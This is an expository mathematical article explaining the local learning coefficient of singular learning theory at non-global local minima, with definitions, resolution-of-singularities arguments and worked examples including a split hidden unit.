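# The local learning coefficient at local minima of the population loss that are not global

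## Population loss, free energy and the global learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a statistical model's loss is around a particular setting of its parameters, most often the weights of a trained neural network. Roughly, a low coefficient means there is a lot of room to move the parameters before the loss gets noticeably worse. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a measure of a network's complexity in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and estimated it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Researchers have since tracked it through training. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that the estimates jump at discrete moments, as a new piece of internal structure forms.

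The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s. The theory's central theorem concerns the parameters that minimise the population loss globally, and its best-understood case is when those parameters reproduce the true distribution of the data exactly. A trained network may instead be at a local minimum that is not global. No parameter near such a minimum gives the true distribution, and the theorem applies there only under an extra condition.

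### The loss and its minima

A model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a closed and bounded set W of d-dimensional space. For a network, w lists the weights and x is an input together with its correct output. The data X₁, …, X_n are independent draws from an unknown distribution q, the truth. The model has an empirical loss on the sample and a population loss under the truth:

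L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w)

L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx

Training can compute the empirical loss, which approaches the population loss as the sample grows. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in deep learning, are both negative log likelihoods.

How far the model at w lies from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x|w)] dx. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p(x|w) equals q(x). With S = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx for the entropy of the truth, L(w) = K(w) + S. Since S does not depend on w, the loss and the divergence have the same minima. For any reference parameter w*, the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) equals K(w) − K(w*). (Lau and colleagues print the relation with a minus sign before S, which does no harm, because the constant cancels from every difference.)

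A model with one parameter is enough to show the kinds of minimum. Let w run from −3 to 3, and let p(x|w) be the normal distribution with variance 1 and mean g(w) = (w + 2)√(6w² − 16w + 16). Let the truth be the normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 0. The divergence between two such normals is half the squared difference of their means, so

K(w) = g(w)²/2 = 3w⁴ + 4w³ − 12w² + 32.

From left to right, this curve falls to 0 at w = −2, rises to 32 at w = 0, falls to 27 at w = 1 and rises from then on. The points w = −2 and w = 1 are both local minima, meaning that each has a ball around it in which no parameter has a smaller loss. Only w = −2 is a global minimum. The point w = 1 is a non-global local minimum because it has the smallest loss between 0 and 2, but not in all of W.

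Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, call a local minimum spurious if it is not global. They also distinguish strict minima, where every other nearby parameter has a larger loss, from flat minima, where some nearby parameters have the same loss.

Making a network bigger does not always remove its spurious minima. Zimmermann and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The task was to copy a fixed target network of the same type. They constructed a target with two inputs and three hidden units for which the population loss has a spurious minimum at every width of three or more, even though networks of these widths can copy the target perfectly.

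The truth is realizable when some parameter in W gives exactly q, that is, when the divergence K reaches zero. Both the copying task and the one-parameter example are realizable. But realizability is a property of the whole of W and can fail locally. In the one-parameter example, K is at least 27 for w between 0 and 2, so the truth is not locally realizable around w = 1.

### Regular and singular models

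Classical statistics assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls the truth regular for a model when L has exactly one global minimiser w₀ and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite at w₀. The loss then rises quadratically in every direction away from w₀. Otherwise, the truth is singular for the model.

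Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Both conditions depend only on the model, not on the true distribution. The Fisher information measures how fast the distribution p(x|w) changes as w moves.

The one-parameter example shows that these definitions can disagree. The truth is regular for the model, since K has a single global minimum and its second derivative there is 72. But g takes the same value at several values of w, so the model is singular by the other definition. The Hessian and the Fisher information can also differ. At w = −2 both are 72, consistent with Watanabe's remark that they coincide at w₀ when the truth is realizable. At w = 1 the second derivative of the loss is 36, but the Fisher information is 0.

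Neural networks are singular under either definition, except in special cases. If all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output. The best parameters then form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points, and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues along them. Mixture models, hidden Markov models and other models with hidden variables are also singular.

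### Evidence and free energy

A Bayesian statistician starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over the parameters, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data. The product is φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). Divided by its total mass, it becomes the posterior, which describes how plausible each parameter is after the data have come in. The total mass is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, and minus its logarithm is the free energy:

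F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The evidence is the probability (or density) that the model assigns to the whole sample, averaged over the prior. A low free energy therefore means that the model and prior together predicted the data well, and statisticians use the free energy to choose between models.

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives two identities that explain why the free energy F_n is important. The average of F_n over possible samples is nS plus the divergence of the model's distribution for the whole sample from the true one. The average increase from F_n to F_{n+1} is the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction on one new data point, so plotting this increase against n gives a learning curve.

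In the regular case the growth follows from a short calculation. Let ŵ be the parameter with the lowest empirical loss, and let J be the Hessian of L at w₀. For large n, only parameters close to ŵ contribute noticeably to the evidence. There nL_n(w) is close to nL_n(ŵ) plus the quadratic form (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀJ(w − ŵ). That leaves a Gaussian integral, whose value is (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of det J. The prior enters only through its value at w₀. Taking minus the logarithm gives

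F_n = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + O_p(1).

Here O_p(1) is a random remainder that is bounded in probability, meaning that for any δ > 0, some fixed bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all large n. The two leading terms are Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each parameter adds half of log n, which is about 4.6 when n is 10,000. Replacing ŵ with w₀ changes only the remainder.

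The calculation breaks down for singular models, because det J is zero and the Gaussian integral diverges. Watanabe's theorem supplies the replacement:

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The number λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In the regular case, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive at the best parameters, and it is often much smaller.

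Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, restate the theorem with its hypotheses. The log density ratio log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w) must be analytic in w, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point, and must satisfy integrability bounds. W must be defined by finitely many analytic inequalities, and the prior must be well behaved. The log density ratio must also have relatively finite variance, meaning that its mean square is bounded by a constant multiple of its mean. This condition holds automatically if the truth is realizable or regular, and can fail if it is neither.

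### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

The learning coefficient has a geometric meaning that needs no data. Let V(ε) be the prior mass of all parameters whose loss exceeds the global minimum by at most ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant c. The exponent λ is always a rational number, and m lies between 1 and d. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold.

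A rough argument connects this volume to the free energy. Suppose we replace L_n with L in the evidence. Parameters with an excess loss well above 1/n would then have exponentially small weight, and those below 1/n would keep most of their weight. After we factor out exp(−nL(w₀)), the integral is about V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is about λ log n − (m−1) log log n. The weak step is replacing L_n with L, and the variance condition is meant to control the resulting error.

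Lau and colleagues illustrate with two losses, each in two parameters, that show how much λ can vary. Under a uniform prior on the square where w₁ and w₂ run from −1 to 1, prior mass is proportional to area. The constant factor does not affect the exponent, so we can use area directly.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This value of λ equals d/2, as expected for a regular minimum.

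For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the minimum is not a point but the whole cross made of the two axes. Fix a positive w₂. The condition w₁²w₂⁴ ≤ ε allows |w₁| up to √ε/w₂², or up to 1 if that is smaller, and the switch happens at w₂ = ε^(1/4). In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, the strip below the switch has area ε^(1/4). The part above it has area

∫ √ε/w₂² dw₂, from ε^(1/4) to 1, which is ε^(1/4) − √ε.

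Four such quarters give V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the neighbourhood of the cross has an area of 0.76, almost a fifth of the square's total area of 4. Both models have two parameters, but with 10,000 data points the term λ log n is about 9.2 for the bowl and 2.3 for the cross.

Both examples have multiplicity 1. For Levine's example w₁²w₂², the same integration gives 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because both axes are equally degenerate, whereas in w₁²w₂⁴ the fourth power makes one axis more degenerate than the other.

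Rules that Watanabe lists in the 2022 review give the same exponents without integration. For terms in separate parameters, the coefficient of a sum is the sum of the terms' coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smallest of its factors' coefficients. Since w² has coefficient 1/2 and w⁴ has 1/4, the bowl has coefficient 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the cross has 1/4.

The Hessian alone is not enough to find these values. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the coefficient at a local minimum is at least half the rank of the Hessian there. For the bowl, the rank is 2 and the coefficient equals the lower bound of 1. At the centre of the cross, all second derivatives vanish, so the lower bound is only 0.

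The global formula depends only on the loss near its lowest points. In the one-parameter example, the share of the evidence from the valley around w = 1 shrinks roughly like exp(−27n), so only the shape of the loss near w = −2 determines λ.

Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it can stop at a minimum that is not global. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) simulated gradient descent from 10,000 random starting points on the population loss of a ReLU network with 17 hidden units. Only about 13% of the runs reached the global minimum, although the target network had the same size. To describe the parameter where training stopped, a coefficient must therefore come from the volume in a small ball around that parameter. The local learning coefficient is defined this way.

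## The coefficient as a volume exponent around a local minimum

Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, first derived the local learning coefficient from a free energy formula restricted to a ball. The later version of their paper, *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defines the coefficient by a volume instead. At a non-global minimum, the volume can have a well-defined exponent even where the free energy formula fails.

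### The definition

Let w* be a local minimum of L in the interior of W. Choose a closed ball B(w*), centred on w*, on which L(w*) is the smallest value of L. Lau and colleagues then measure the part of the ball where the excess loss is below ε. With the prior included, its mass is

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw, taken over all w in B(w*) with L(w) − L(w*) < ε.

As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ(w*) (log 1/ε)^(m(w*)−1)

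for some positive constant c. The exponent λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient, and m(w*) is the local multiplicity. This is the global formula with the ball in place of W and L(w*) in place of the lowest loss anywhere. In other words, λ(w*) is the ordinary learning coefficient of a smaller problem, in which the ball is the whole parameter space.

An equivalent definition uses the local zeta function

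ζ(z) = ∫ (K(w) − K(w*))^z φ̄(w) dw, taken over B(w*),

where φ̄ is the prior divided by its mass on the ball and K(w) − K(w*) is again the excess loss. The integral converges when the complex number z has a positive real part. Beyond that region ζ extends to the whole complex plane, except for poles, which are points where it blows up like a negative power of the distance. All the poles are negative real numbers. The largest is −λ(w*), and its order (the negative power in question) is m(w*).

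Grouping the points of the ball by their excess loss t shows why the two definitions agree. The zeta function becomes ∫ t^z dV(t). If V(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1, this integral equals λ/(z + λ), which has a pole at −λ. An extra factor of log(1/t) in V would make it a double pole. For complex analytic functions, Grulha (2026) proves in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* that the expansion of the volume determines the poles, and that the poles with their coefficients determine the expansion.

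A third version uses only real numbers. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states it for any real analytic function. The integral of the excess loss raised to the power −s, taken near w*, is finite when s is below λ(w*) and infinite when s is above it. For an excess loss of w² in one dimension, the integral of |w|^(−2s) near 0 is finite exactly when s is below 1/2, so the coefficient is 1/2.

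### Why the definition subtracts K(w*)

The global theory subtracts K₀, the minimum of K over W. This does not work at a non-global minimum w*, where K(w*) exceeds K₀ by a positive gap and K is at least K(w*) throughout the ball. Once ε is smaller than the gap, no point of the ball satisfies K(w) − K₀ < ε, so the volume is zero and has no exponent. The zeta function has no poles either, because (K(w) − K₀)^z stays finite over the whole ball for every z.

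Subtracting K(w*) makes the value at the bottom of the basin zero. It also removes the need to know K₀, which is useful for neural networks because their lowest achievable loss is usually unknown.

### Resolution of singularities

The volume follows a power law even though the lowest points near w* can form curves that cross or have cusps, and the loss can rise at different rates in different directions. The reason is resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) states the theorem for every function F that is real analytic near a point, vanishes there and is not zero everywhere nearby. After a suitable substitution w = π(u), F becomes a product of powers of the new coordinates, times a factor that never vanishes.

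For the excess loss, which is never negative, the powers are even, and a further small adjustment of the coordinates absorbs the extra factor:

L(π(u)) − L(w*) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

|π′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d|

Here |π′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the substitution scales volume, and b is a positive function. The k's and h's are nonnegative integers. One set of coordinates generally cannot cover the whole neighbourhood, so the theorem gives several overlapping patches, called charts, each with its own k's and h's.

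In these coordinates the zeta function splits into one-dimensional integrals. Each coordinate contributes a factor like

∫ u^(2kz + h) du, from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2kz + h + 1).

This factor has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The largest pole over all coordinates and charts gives the coefficient:

λ(w*) = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j).

Coordinates with k_j = 0 produce no pole, so the formula omits them. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain the minimum. The formula implies that λ(w*) is rational and that m(w*) is at most d. Saito's *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007), a note answering questions from Watanabe, proves the same formula for real algebraic functions.

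An example from Lau and colleagues shows the method at work. They take a model with two parameters and

K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

K vanishes on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Near the origin the first factor is close to 1, so only (w₁² + w₂²)⁴ affects λ. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁⁸(1 + u₂²)⁴, with Jacobian |u₁|. The factor in u₂ never vanishes, so k₁ = 4 and h₁ = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4. (A second chart, with the two parameters swapped, gives the same value.) On the line, the second factor is positive and K behaves like (w₁ − 1)², which gives λ = 1/2. The isolated minimum is therefore more degenerate than the minima on the line, although counting flat directions would give the opposite ranking.

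Many published thresholds from algebraic geometry need care here because they are for complex variables, and Saito shows that the real and complex values can differ. The complex threshold of a single function is never above 1, but a sum of four squares in four real parameters has a coefficient of 2.

In many cases we can skip the resolution and compare the excess loss with a simpler function. If the excess loss lies between two positive multiples of that function near w*, both have the same exponent. Muta and Imaizumi use this comparison for a linear network with three weight matrices, which multiplies its input by each matrix in turn. The correct output is always zero, so the network makes no error if any one of the matrices is zero. With 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, and 1 output, the network has 23 weights.

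Suppose only the last matrix is zero and the other two have full rank. The loss nearby is then comparable to the sum of the squares of that matrix's 2 entries. A sum of n squares has coefficient n/2, so λ = 1. (Muta and Imaizumi give 1/2 for this case, but their general formula gives 1.) If only the middle matrix is zero, the coefficient is 3/2, and if only the first is zero, it is 5/2. All three parameters compute the same function, so the coefficient depends on the parameter and its surroundings, not just on that function.

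### What the definition requires

None of the calculations so far used the assumption that the model can reproduce the truth. The general argument does not use it either:

1. L(w*) is the smallest value of L on the ball, so the excess loss is zero at w* and never negative on the ball.
2. If L is real analytic near w*, the excess loss is too, since the two differ by a constant.
3. Unless L is constant near w*, Hironaka's theorem applies to the excess loss, and the poles of the resulting integrals give an exponent and a multiplicity.
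4. If the prior is continuous and positive at w*, it lies between two positive constants on a small ball. Including it multiplies the volume by a bounded factor, which leaves the exponent and the multiplicity alone.

The argument depends on the true distribution q only through the shape of L. It doesn't require local realizability, which would imply K(w*) = 0, because the definition subtracts K(w*) whatever its value. The variance condition is also unnecessary, because it controls the empirical loss, which doesn't appear in V(ε).

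*Poles of Archimedean zeta functions for analytic mappings* (2010) proves that the local threshold gives the largest pole when the weight in the integral is nonnegative, positive at the point and concentrated close to it. The requirement that the prior be positive at w* matters because the exponent can change if the prior vanishes there. For an excess loss of w² and a prior density proportional to |w|, the mass of the region |w| < √ε is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 instead of 1/2.

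It is often easy to check that L is analytic. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the population loss is analytic if the loss on a single example is analytic in both the data and the parameters and the data are bounded. This covers squared error and cross-entropy for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), as long as the predicted probabilities stay above zero.

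The literature does not always separate the definition of the local learning coefficient from the theorems about it. Lau and colleagues assume relatively finite variance on the ball before writing down the local zeta function, though they add that the condition serves to establish the free energy formula. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) assumes a realizable truth and defines the coefficient only at parameters that reproduce it. Jin (2026), in the economics paper *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, allows the truth to lie outside the model but defines the coefficient only at global minimisers. Muta and Imaizumi define it at any local minimiser of an analytic loss, which is the generality needed here.

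### The size of the ball

One reason the ball has to be small is that a large ball around a non-global minimum may contain points with lower loss than w*. These points have negative excess loss, so they belong to the region below ε for every ε > 0. The volume of that region then approaches a positive number instead of zero as ε goes to zero.

The other reason applies even if L(w*) is the lowest value on the ball. In the example from Lau and colleagues, the point (1, 0) lies on the line and has coefficient 1/2. A ball around it with a radius above 1 also contains the origin, where the coefficient is 1/4. For small ε, the region around the origin has far more volume than the strip along the line, so the exponent for the whole ball is 1/4, which is the coefficient at the origin and not at (1, 0).

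Lau and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no equally good point in the ball is more degenerate than w*. Muta and Imaizumi take the limit of the exponents as the ball's radius shrinks to zero. They show that the limit exists, and that every sufficiently small ball already gives the limiting value. A smaller ball contains less volume, so shrinking the ball can't lower the exponent. The resolution on one fixed ball gives a finite list of possible exponents, so the exponent can rise only finitely many times. On balls small enough to give the limiting value, the assumption of Lau and colleagues holds automatically.

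### Changing the coordinates

The same network can often be written with different parameters, and a useful measure of degeneracy should not depend on the choice. Let Φ be a local diffeomorphism, a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, and carry the loss over so that corresponding points have equal loss. Near w*, the Jacobian determinant of Φ lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Lau and colleagues conclude that the volume Ṽ(ε) in the new coordinates satisfies

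c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

A change of coordinates can change the volumes, but they shrink at the same rate, so λ(w*) and m(w*) stay the same. The image of a small ball is usually not a ball, but it contains one small ball around the new point and sits inside another, and all small balls give the same exponent. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) makes the argument with the zeta function, where the Jacobian becomes part of the weight, along with the prior.

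Curvature, unlike the coefficient, changes when the parameters are rescaled. If the excess loss is w² and we write w = v/10, it becomes v²/100. The second derivative falls from 2 to 0.02 and the region where the excess loss is below ε becomes ten times as long, but the exponent is still 1/2. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. It can make the minimum look flatter or sharper, but the coefficient stays the same.

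The inverse must be smooth too. The substitution w = v³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. This substitution turns w² into v⁶ and lowers the coefficient from 1/2 to 1/6.

### ReLU networks

ReLU has a kink at zero, and the population loss of a ReLU network need not be analytic. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, give a minimal example with one parameter b. The input x is uniform between −N and N, the target is ReLU(x) and the model is ReLU(x − b). Averaging the squared difference gives

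K(b) = b²/2 − b³/(3N) for b between 0 and N,

K(b) = b²/2 − b³/(6N) for b between −N and 0.

The third derivative jumps from −1/N to −2/N at b = 0, so no single power series describes K around that point. Hironaka's theorem therefore does not apply directly to K.

The volume still has an exponent, λ = 1/2, because K lies between b²/6 and 2b²/3 throughout the interval and b² has exponent 1/2. Analyticity is therefore sufficient for the definition but not necessary. More generally, if analytic inequalities divide the ball into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the loss agrees with a function that is analytic slightly beyond it, then each piece that touches the minimum has its own exponent, and the smallest of these is the exponent of the total volume. Whether the loss of a given ReLU network has this form depends on the architecture and the data distribution.

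Without such structure, the power law can fail. For example, the function exp(−1/w²), with the value 0 at w = 0, is smooth but not analytic there. It is below ε on an interval of length 2/√(log 1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. A definition like Jin's takes the lower limit of log V(ε)/log ε as ε goes to zero, and then lets the radius of the ball go to zero. This still gives a number for exp(−1/w²), which is 0. But a number obtained this way need not be rational and may have no multiplicity.

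The coefficient may well exist for ReLU networks, but the general proof does not guarantee it. Other results that rely on analyticity are not guaranteed to hold either, and Muta and Imaizumi's tests of their Hessian-rank bound were inconclusive for these networks.

### A worked example

Let the data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is N(g(w), 1) with

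g(w) = 1 + w² − w³, for w between −1 and 2,

and the prior is uniform, with density 1/3. The divergence is K(w) = g(w)²/2. It is a polynomial and hence analytic.

The curve falls from 4.5 at w = −1 to 1/2 at w = 0. It then rises to about 0.66 at w = 2/3, passes 1/2 again at w = 1 and reaches its global minimum of 0 at w ≈ 1.4656, where g crosses zero and the model reproduces the truth. It then rises to 4.5 at w = 2. The point w* = 0 is a non-global local minimum with K(w*) = 1/2. A ball around it must have a radius of at most 1, because the loss drops below 1/2 to the right of w = 1, so the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 works.

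Subtracting K(0) gives the excess loss:

K(w) − 1/2 = (w² − w³) + (w² − w³)²/2 = w² a(w), with a(w) = (1 − w) + w²(1 − w)²/2.

On the chosen interval, a(w) decreases from about 1.78 to about 0.53, so the excess loss lies between w²/2 and 2w². For ε up to 1/8, the region where the excess loss is below ε contains every w with |w| < √(ε/2) and no w with |w| > √(2ε), so its length is between √(2ε) and 2√(2ε). Both bounds are proportional to √ε, which gives λ(w*) = 1/2 and m(w*) = 1. Since a(w) approaches 1 at w = 0, for small ε the length is approximately 2√ε and the prior mass is V(ε) ≈ (2/3)√ε.

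Resolution gives the same answer in one step. The new coordinate u = w√a(w) turns the excess loss into u², and its Jacobian does not vanish at zero, so k = 1, h = 0 and λ(w*) = (h + 1)/(2k) = 1/2. If we had subtracted K₀ = 0 instead of 1/2, the region would be empty for every ε below 1/2.

Now keep the model and the parameter w = 0, but let the data come from N(1, 1). Since g(0) = 1, the model reproduces the truth at w = 0, which has become a global minimum. The divergence is

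K(w) = (g(w) − 1)²/2 = w⁴(1 − w)²/2.

Near w = 0 this is about w⁴/2, which is below ε when |w| is less than about (2ε)^(1/4). The length of the region is now proportional to ε^(1/4), so the coefficient is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the region is about 0.24 long, compared with 0.02 when the data came from N(0, 1). The coefficient has halved because the excess loss near w = 0 is now roughly proportional to the square of the change in the model's mean, which is about w². With data from N(0, 1), it was roughly proportional to the change itself.

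## Distance from the truth and distance from the trained network

In the worked example, the parameter w = 0 had coefficient 1/4 when the model reproduced the truth there and 1/2 when it did not, although the model was the same in both cases. The excess loss is the distance from the truth to the distribution at w, minus the distance from the truth to the distribution at w*. It equals the distance between the distributions at w and w* if w* reproduces the truth, which a non-global minimum never does.

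### No nearby parameter reproduces the truth

Let w* be a non-global local minimum, let K₀ be the smallest value of K on W, and take a ball around w* on which K is never less than K(w*).

1. K₀ ≥ 0, because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative.
2. K(w*) > K₀, because w* is not a global minimum.
3. Every w in the ball therefore has K(w) ≥ K(w*) > K₀ ≥ 0, so p(x|w) differs from q.

The truth is therefore never locally realizable around w*, even if some distant parameter reproduces it exactly. Muta and Imaizumi, for example, assume that some parameter attains the lowest loss that any function could, which for the usual losses amounts to realizability. That assumption makes K₀ zero but does not lower K anywhere in the ball.

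### The cross term

Regression is an example of how local unrealizability affects the excess loss. Suppose a network with parameter w computes g_w(x), and the model for the output y is normal with mean g_w(x) and variance 1. The true outputs have mean f(x) and the same variance. Let ⟨a, b⟩ = E[a(x)b(x)], where E is the average over the inputs, and let ‖a‖² = ⟨a, a⟩. Then K(w) = ½‖g_w − f‖².

Let g_* be the function at w*, and let r = g_* − f be the residual, the error that remains at w*. Since g_w − f = (g_w − g_*) + r, expanding the square gives

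K(w) = ½‖g_w − g_*‖² + ⟨g_w − g_*, r⟩ + ½‖r‖².

The last term is K(w*). Subtracting it leaves

L(w) − L(w*) = ½‖g_w − g_*‖² + ⟨g_w − g_*, r⟩.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) uses the same identity for the training loss, with the training labels in place of f.

The term ½‖g_w − g_*‖² is the divergence from the reference, D(w), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(·|w*) to p(·|w). It depends on how much the network's outputs have changed, whether or not the change was an improvement. The cross term is positive if the change tends to push the outputs further in the direction of their existing error, and negative if it tends to correct them. When w* reproduces the truth, r is zero, so the cross term vanishes and the excess loss equals D(w).

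Near w*, the cross term is of second order in w − w*, the same order as the leading part of D, even though the cross term is linear in g_w − g_* and D is quadratic in it. This is because the gradient of the loss is zero at w*, so ⟨∂g/∂w_j, r⟩ = 0 for every parameter w_j, and the part of g_w − g_* that is linear in w − w* contributes nothing to the cross term. The cross term can therefore add to the curvature of D or cancel it.

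### The Hessian and the Fisher information

Differentiating the identity twice at w* gives

∇²L(w*) = E[∇g ∇gᵀ] + E[r ∇²g].

The first matrix is the Fisher information, which is also the Hessian of D. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use this fact in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* to argue that the two kinds of neighbourhood are closely related. The second matrix comes from the cross term and is zero if r is zero or g is linear in the parameters.

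The same difference appears outside regression. The Hessian of L and the Fisher information at w* are both averages of −∇² log p(x|w) evaluated at w*, the first over data from the truth q and the second over data from the model p(·|w*). If these distributions are equal, so are the matrices. In the one-parameter example with minima at −2 and 1, the Fisher information at w = 1 was 0, so the whole second derivative of 36 came from the cross term.

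A model whose mean moves around a circle shows both effects of the cross term. Let the data be points in the plane, and let the model at w be the normal distribution with mean (sin w, cos w) and variance 1 in each direction. The true mean is (0, c), with c positive, so the loss has a minimum at w = 0. There

D(w) = 1 − cos w, and L(w) − L(0) = c(1 − cos w).

The Fisher information is 1, while the second derivative of the loss is c. The cross term doubles the curvature at c = 2, where the true mean lies outside the circle, and halves it at c = 1/2. At c = 0 the true mean is the centre of the circle, so all the models are equally far from it and the loss is constant.

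For every positive c, however, the excess loss still rises quadratically, so the coefficient is 1/2, the usual d/2 of a regular truth. Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, gives a formula for a quantity that the mismatch between truth and model does affect, the singular fluctuation:

ν = ½ tr(I J⁻¹),

where J is the Hessian and I is the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ over data from the truth. For large n, the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction on new data exceeds its expected loss on the training data by about 2ν/n. On the circle, I is 1 and J is c, so the gap is about 1/(cn). It doubles when c falls from 1 to 1/2, but λ does not move.

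The cross term can change the coefficient only if it changes the power at which the loss rises in some direction, for example from a fourth power to a square.

### A hidden unit split in two

Duplicating a hidden unit of a trained network creates directions of this kind. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) used duplicated units in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* to prove that networks with one hidden layer can have local minima that are not global.

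A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and no biases computes sφ(b·x), where φ is a smooth activation function such as tanh, s is the output weight and b is the pair of input weights. Suppose its population loss has a local minimum at s = s*, b = b*, where s* is nonzero and the Hessian is positive definite.

A network with two hidden units computes v₁φ(a₁·x) + v₂φ(a₂·x) and has six parameters. Splitting the original unit gives both new units its input weights b* and divides its output weight s* between them in shares t and 1 − t, so that v₁ = ts* and v₂ = (1 − t)s*. The network computes the same function for every t. We write w* for such a point with t strictly between 0 and 1.

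The following coordinates, a slight variant of those of Fukumizu and Amari, separate the directions that matter:

- s = v₁ + v₂, the total output weight
- t = v₁/s, the first unit's share
- b = ta₁ + (1 − t)a₂, the weighted mean of the input weights
- δ = a₁ − a₂, the difference between the input weights

This change of coordinates is smooth with a smooth inverse near w*, so it leaves the coefficient alone. In a Taylor expansion in δ, the linear terms cancel because b is the weighted mean:

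g_w(x) = sφ(b·x) + ½t(1 − t)sφ″(b·x)(δ·x)² + terms of third order in δ.

Pulling the two units apart therefore changes the output only to second order. The excess loss becomes

L(w) − L(w*) = (excess loss of the one-unit network at s, b) + ½t(1 − t)δᵀCδ + smaller terms,

where C = s* E[r(x)φ″(b*·x)xxᵀ]. This two-by-two matrix, which Ding and colleagues call the inner Hessian of the unit, comes entirely from the cross term.

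Assume that C is positive definite. The loss then rises quadratically in s, in the two components of b and in the two components of δ. It stays constant along t as long as the others keep their values at w*. Near w*, the excess loss lies between two positive multiples of

(s − s*)² + |b − b*|² + |δ|²,

which is a sum of five squares. Hence λ(w*) = 5/2 and m(w*) = 1.

The same formula shows that w* is not a global minimum, provided W is large enough to contain points with δ = 0 and t below 0 or above 1. These points compute the same function as w* and so have the same loss. But the factor t(1 − t) is negative there, so the loss falls below its value at w* as δ moves away from zero. Fukumizu and Amari state their theorem for the training error, but the argument uses only derivatives of an average loss, so it also works for the population loss. They also show that if C is negative definite,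 the minima lie outside the segment and the saddle points inside it. If C has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle point.

Now keep the network and w* but let the truth be f = g_*. The residual is zero, so C is zero and the excess loss equals D. With φ and its derivatives evaluated at b*·x,

D(w) = ½‖(s − s*)φ + s*φ′·((b − b*)·x) + ½t(1 − t)s*φ″·(δ·x)² + smaller terms‖².

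This case needs an assumption of its own: the six functions φ, φ′x₁, φ′x₂, φ″x₁², φ″x₁x₂ and φ″x₂² must be linearly independent. Then the terms in s, b and δ cannot cancel one another, and D lies between two positive multiples of

(s − s*)² + |b − b*|² + |δ|⁴.

The three squares contribute 3/2. The region |δ|⁴ < ε is a disc of radius ε^(1/4), whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so δ contributes 1/2 and the coefficient is 2. The assumption holds for tanh if b* is nonzero and the inputs have a positive density on some open region.

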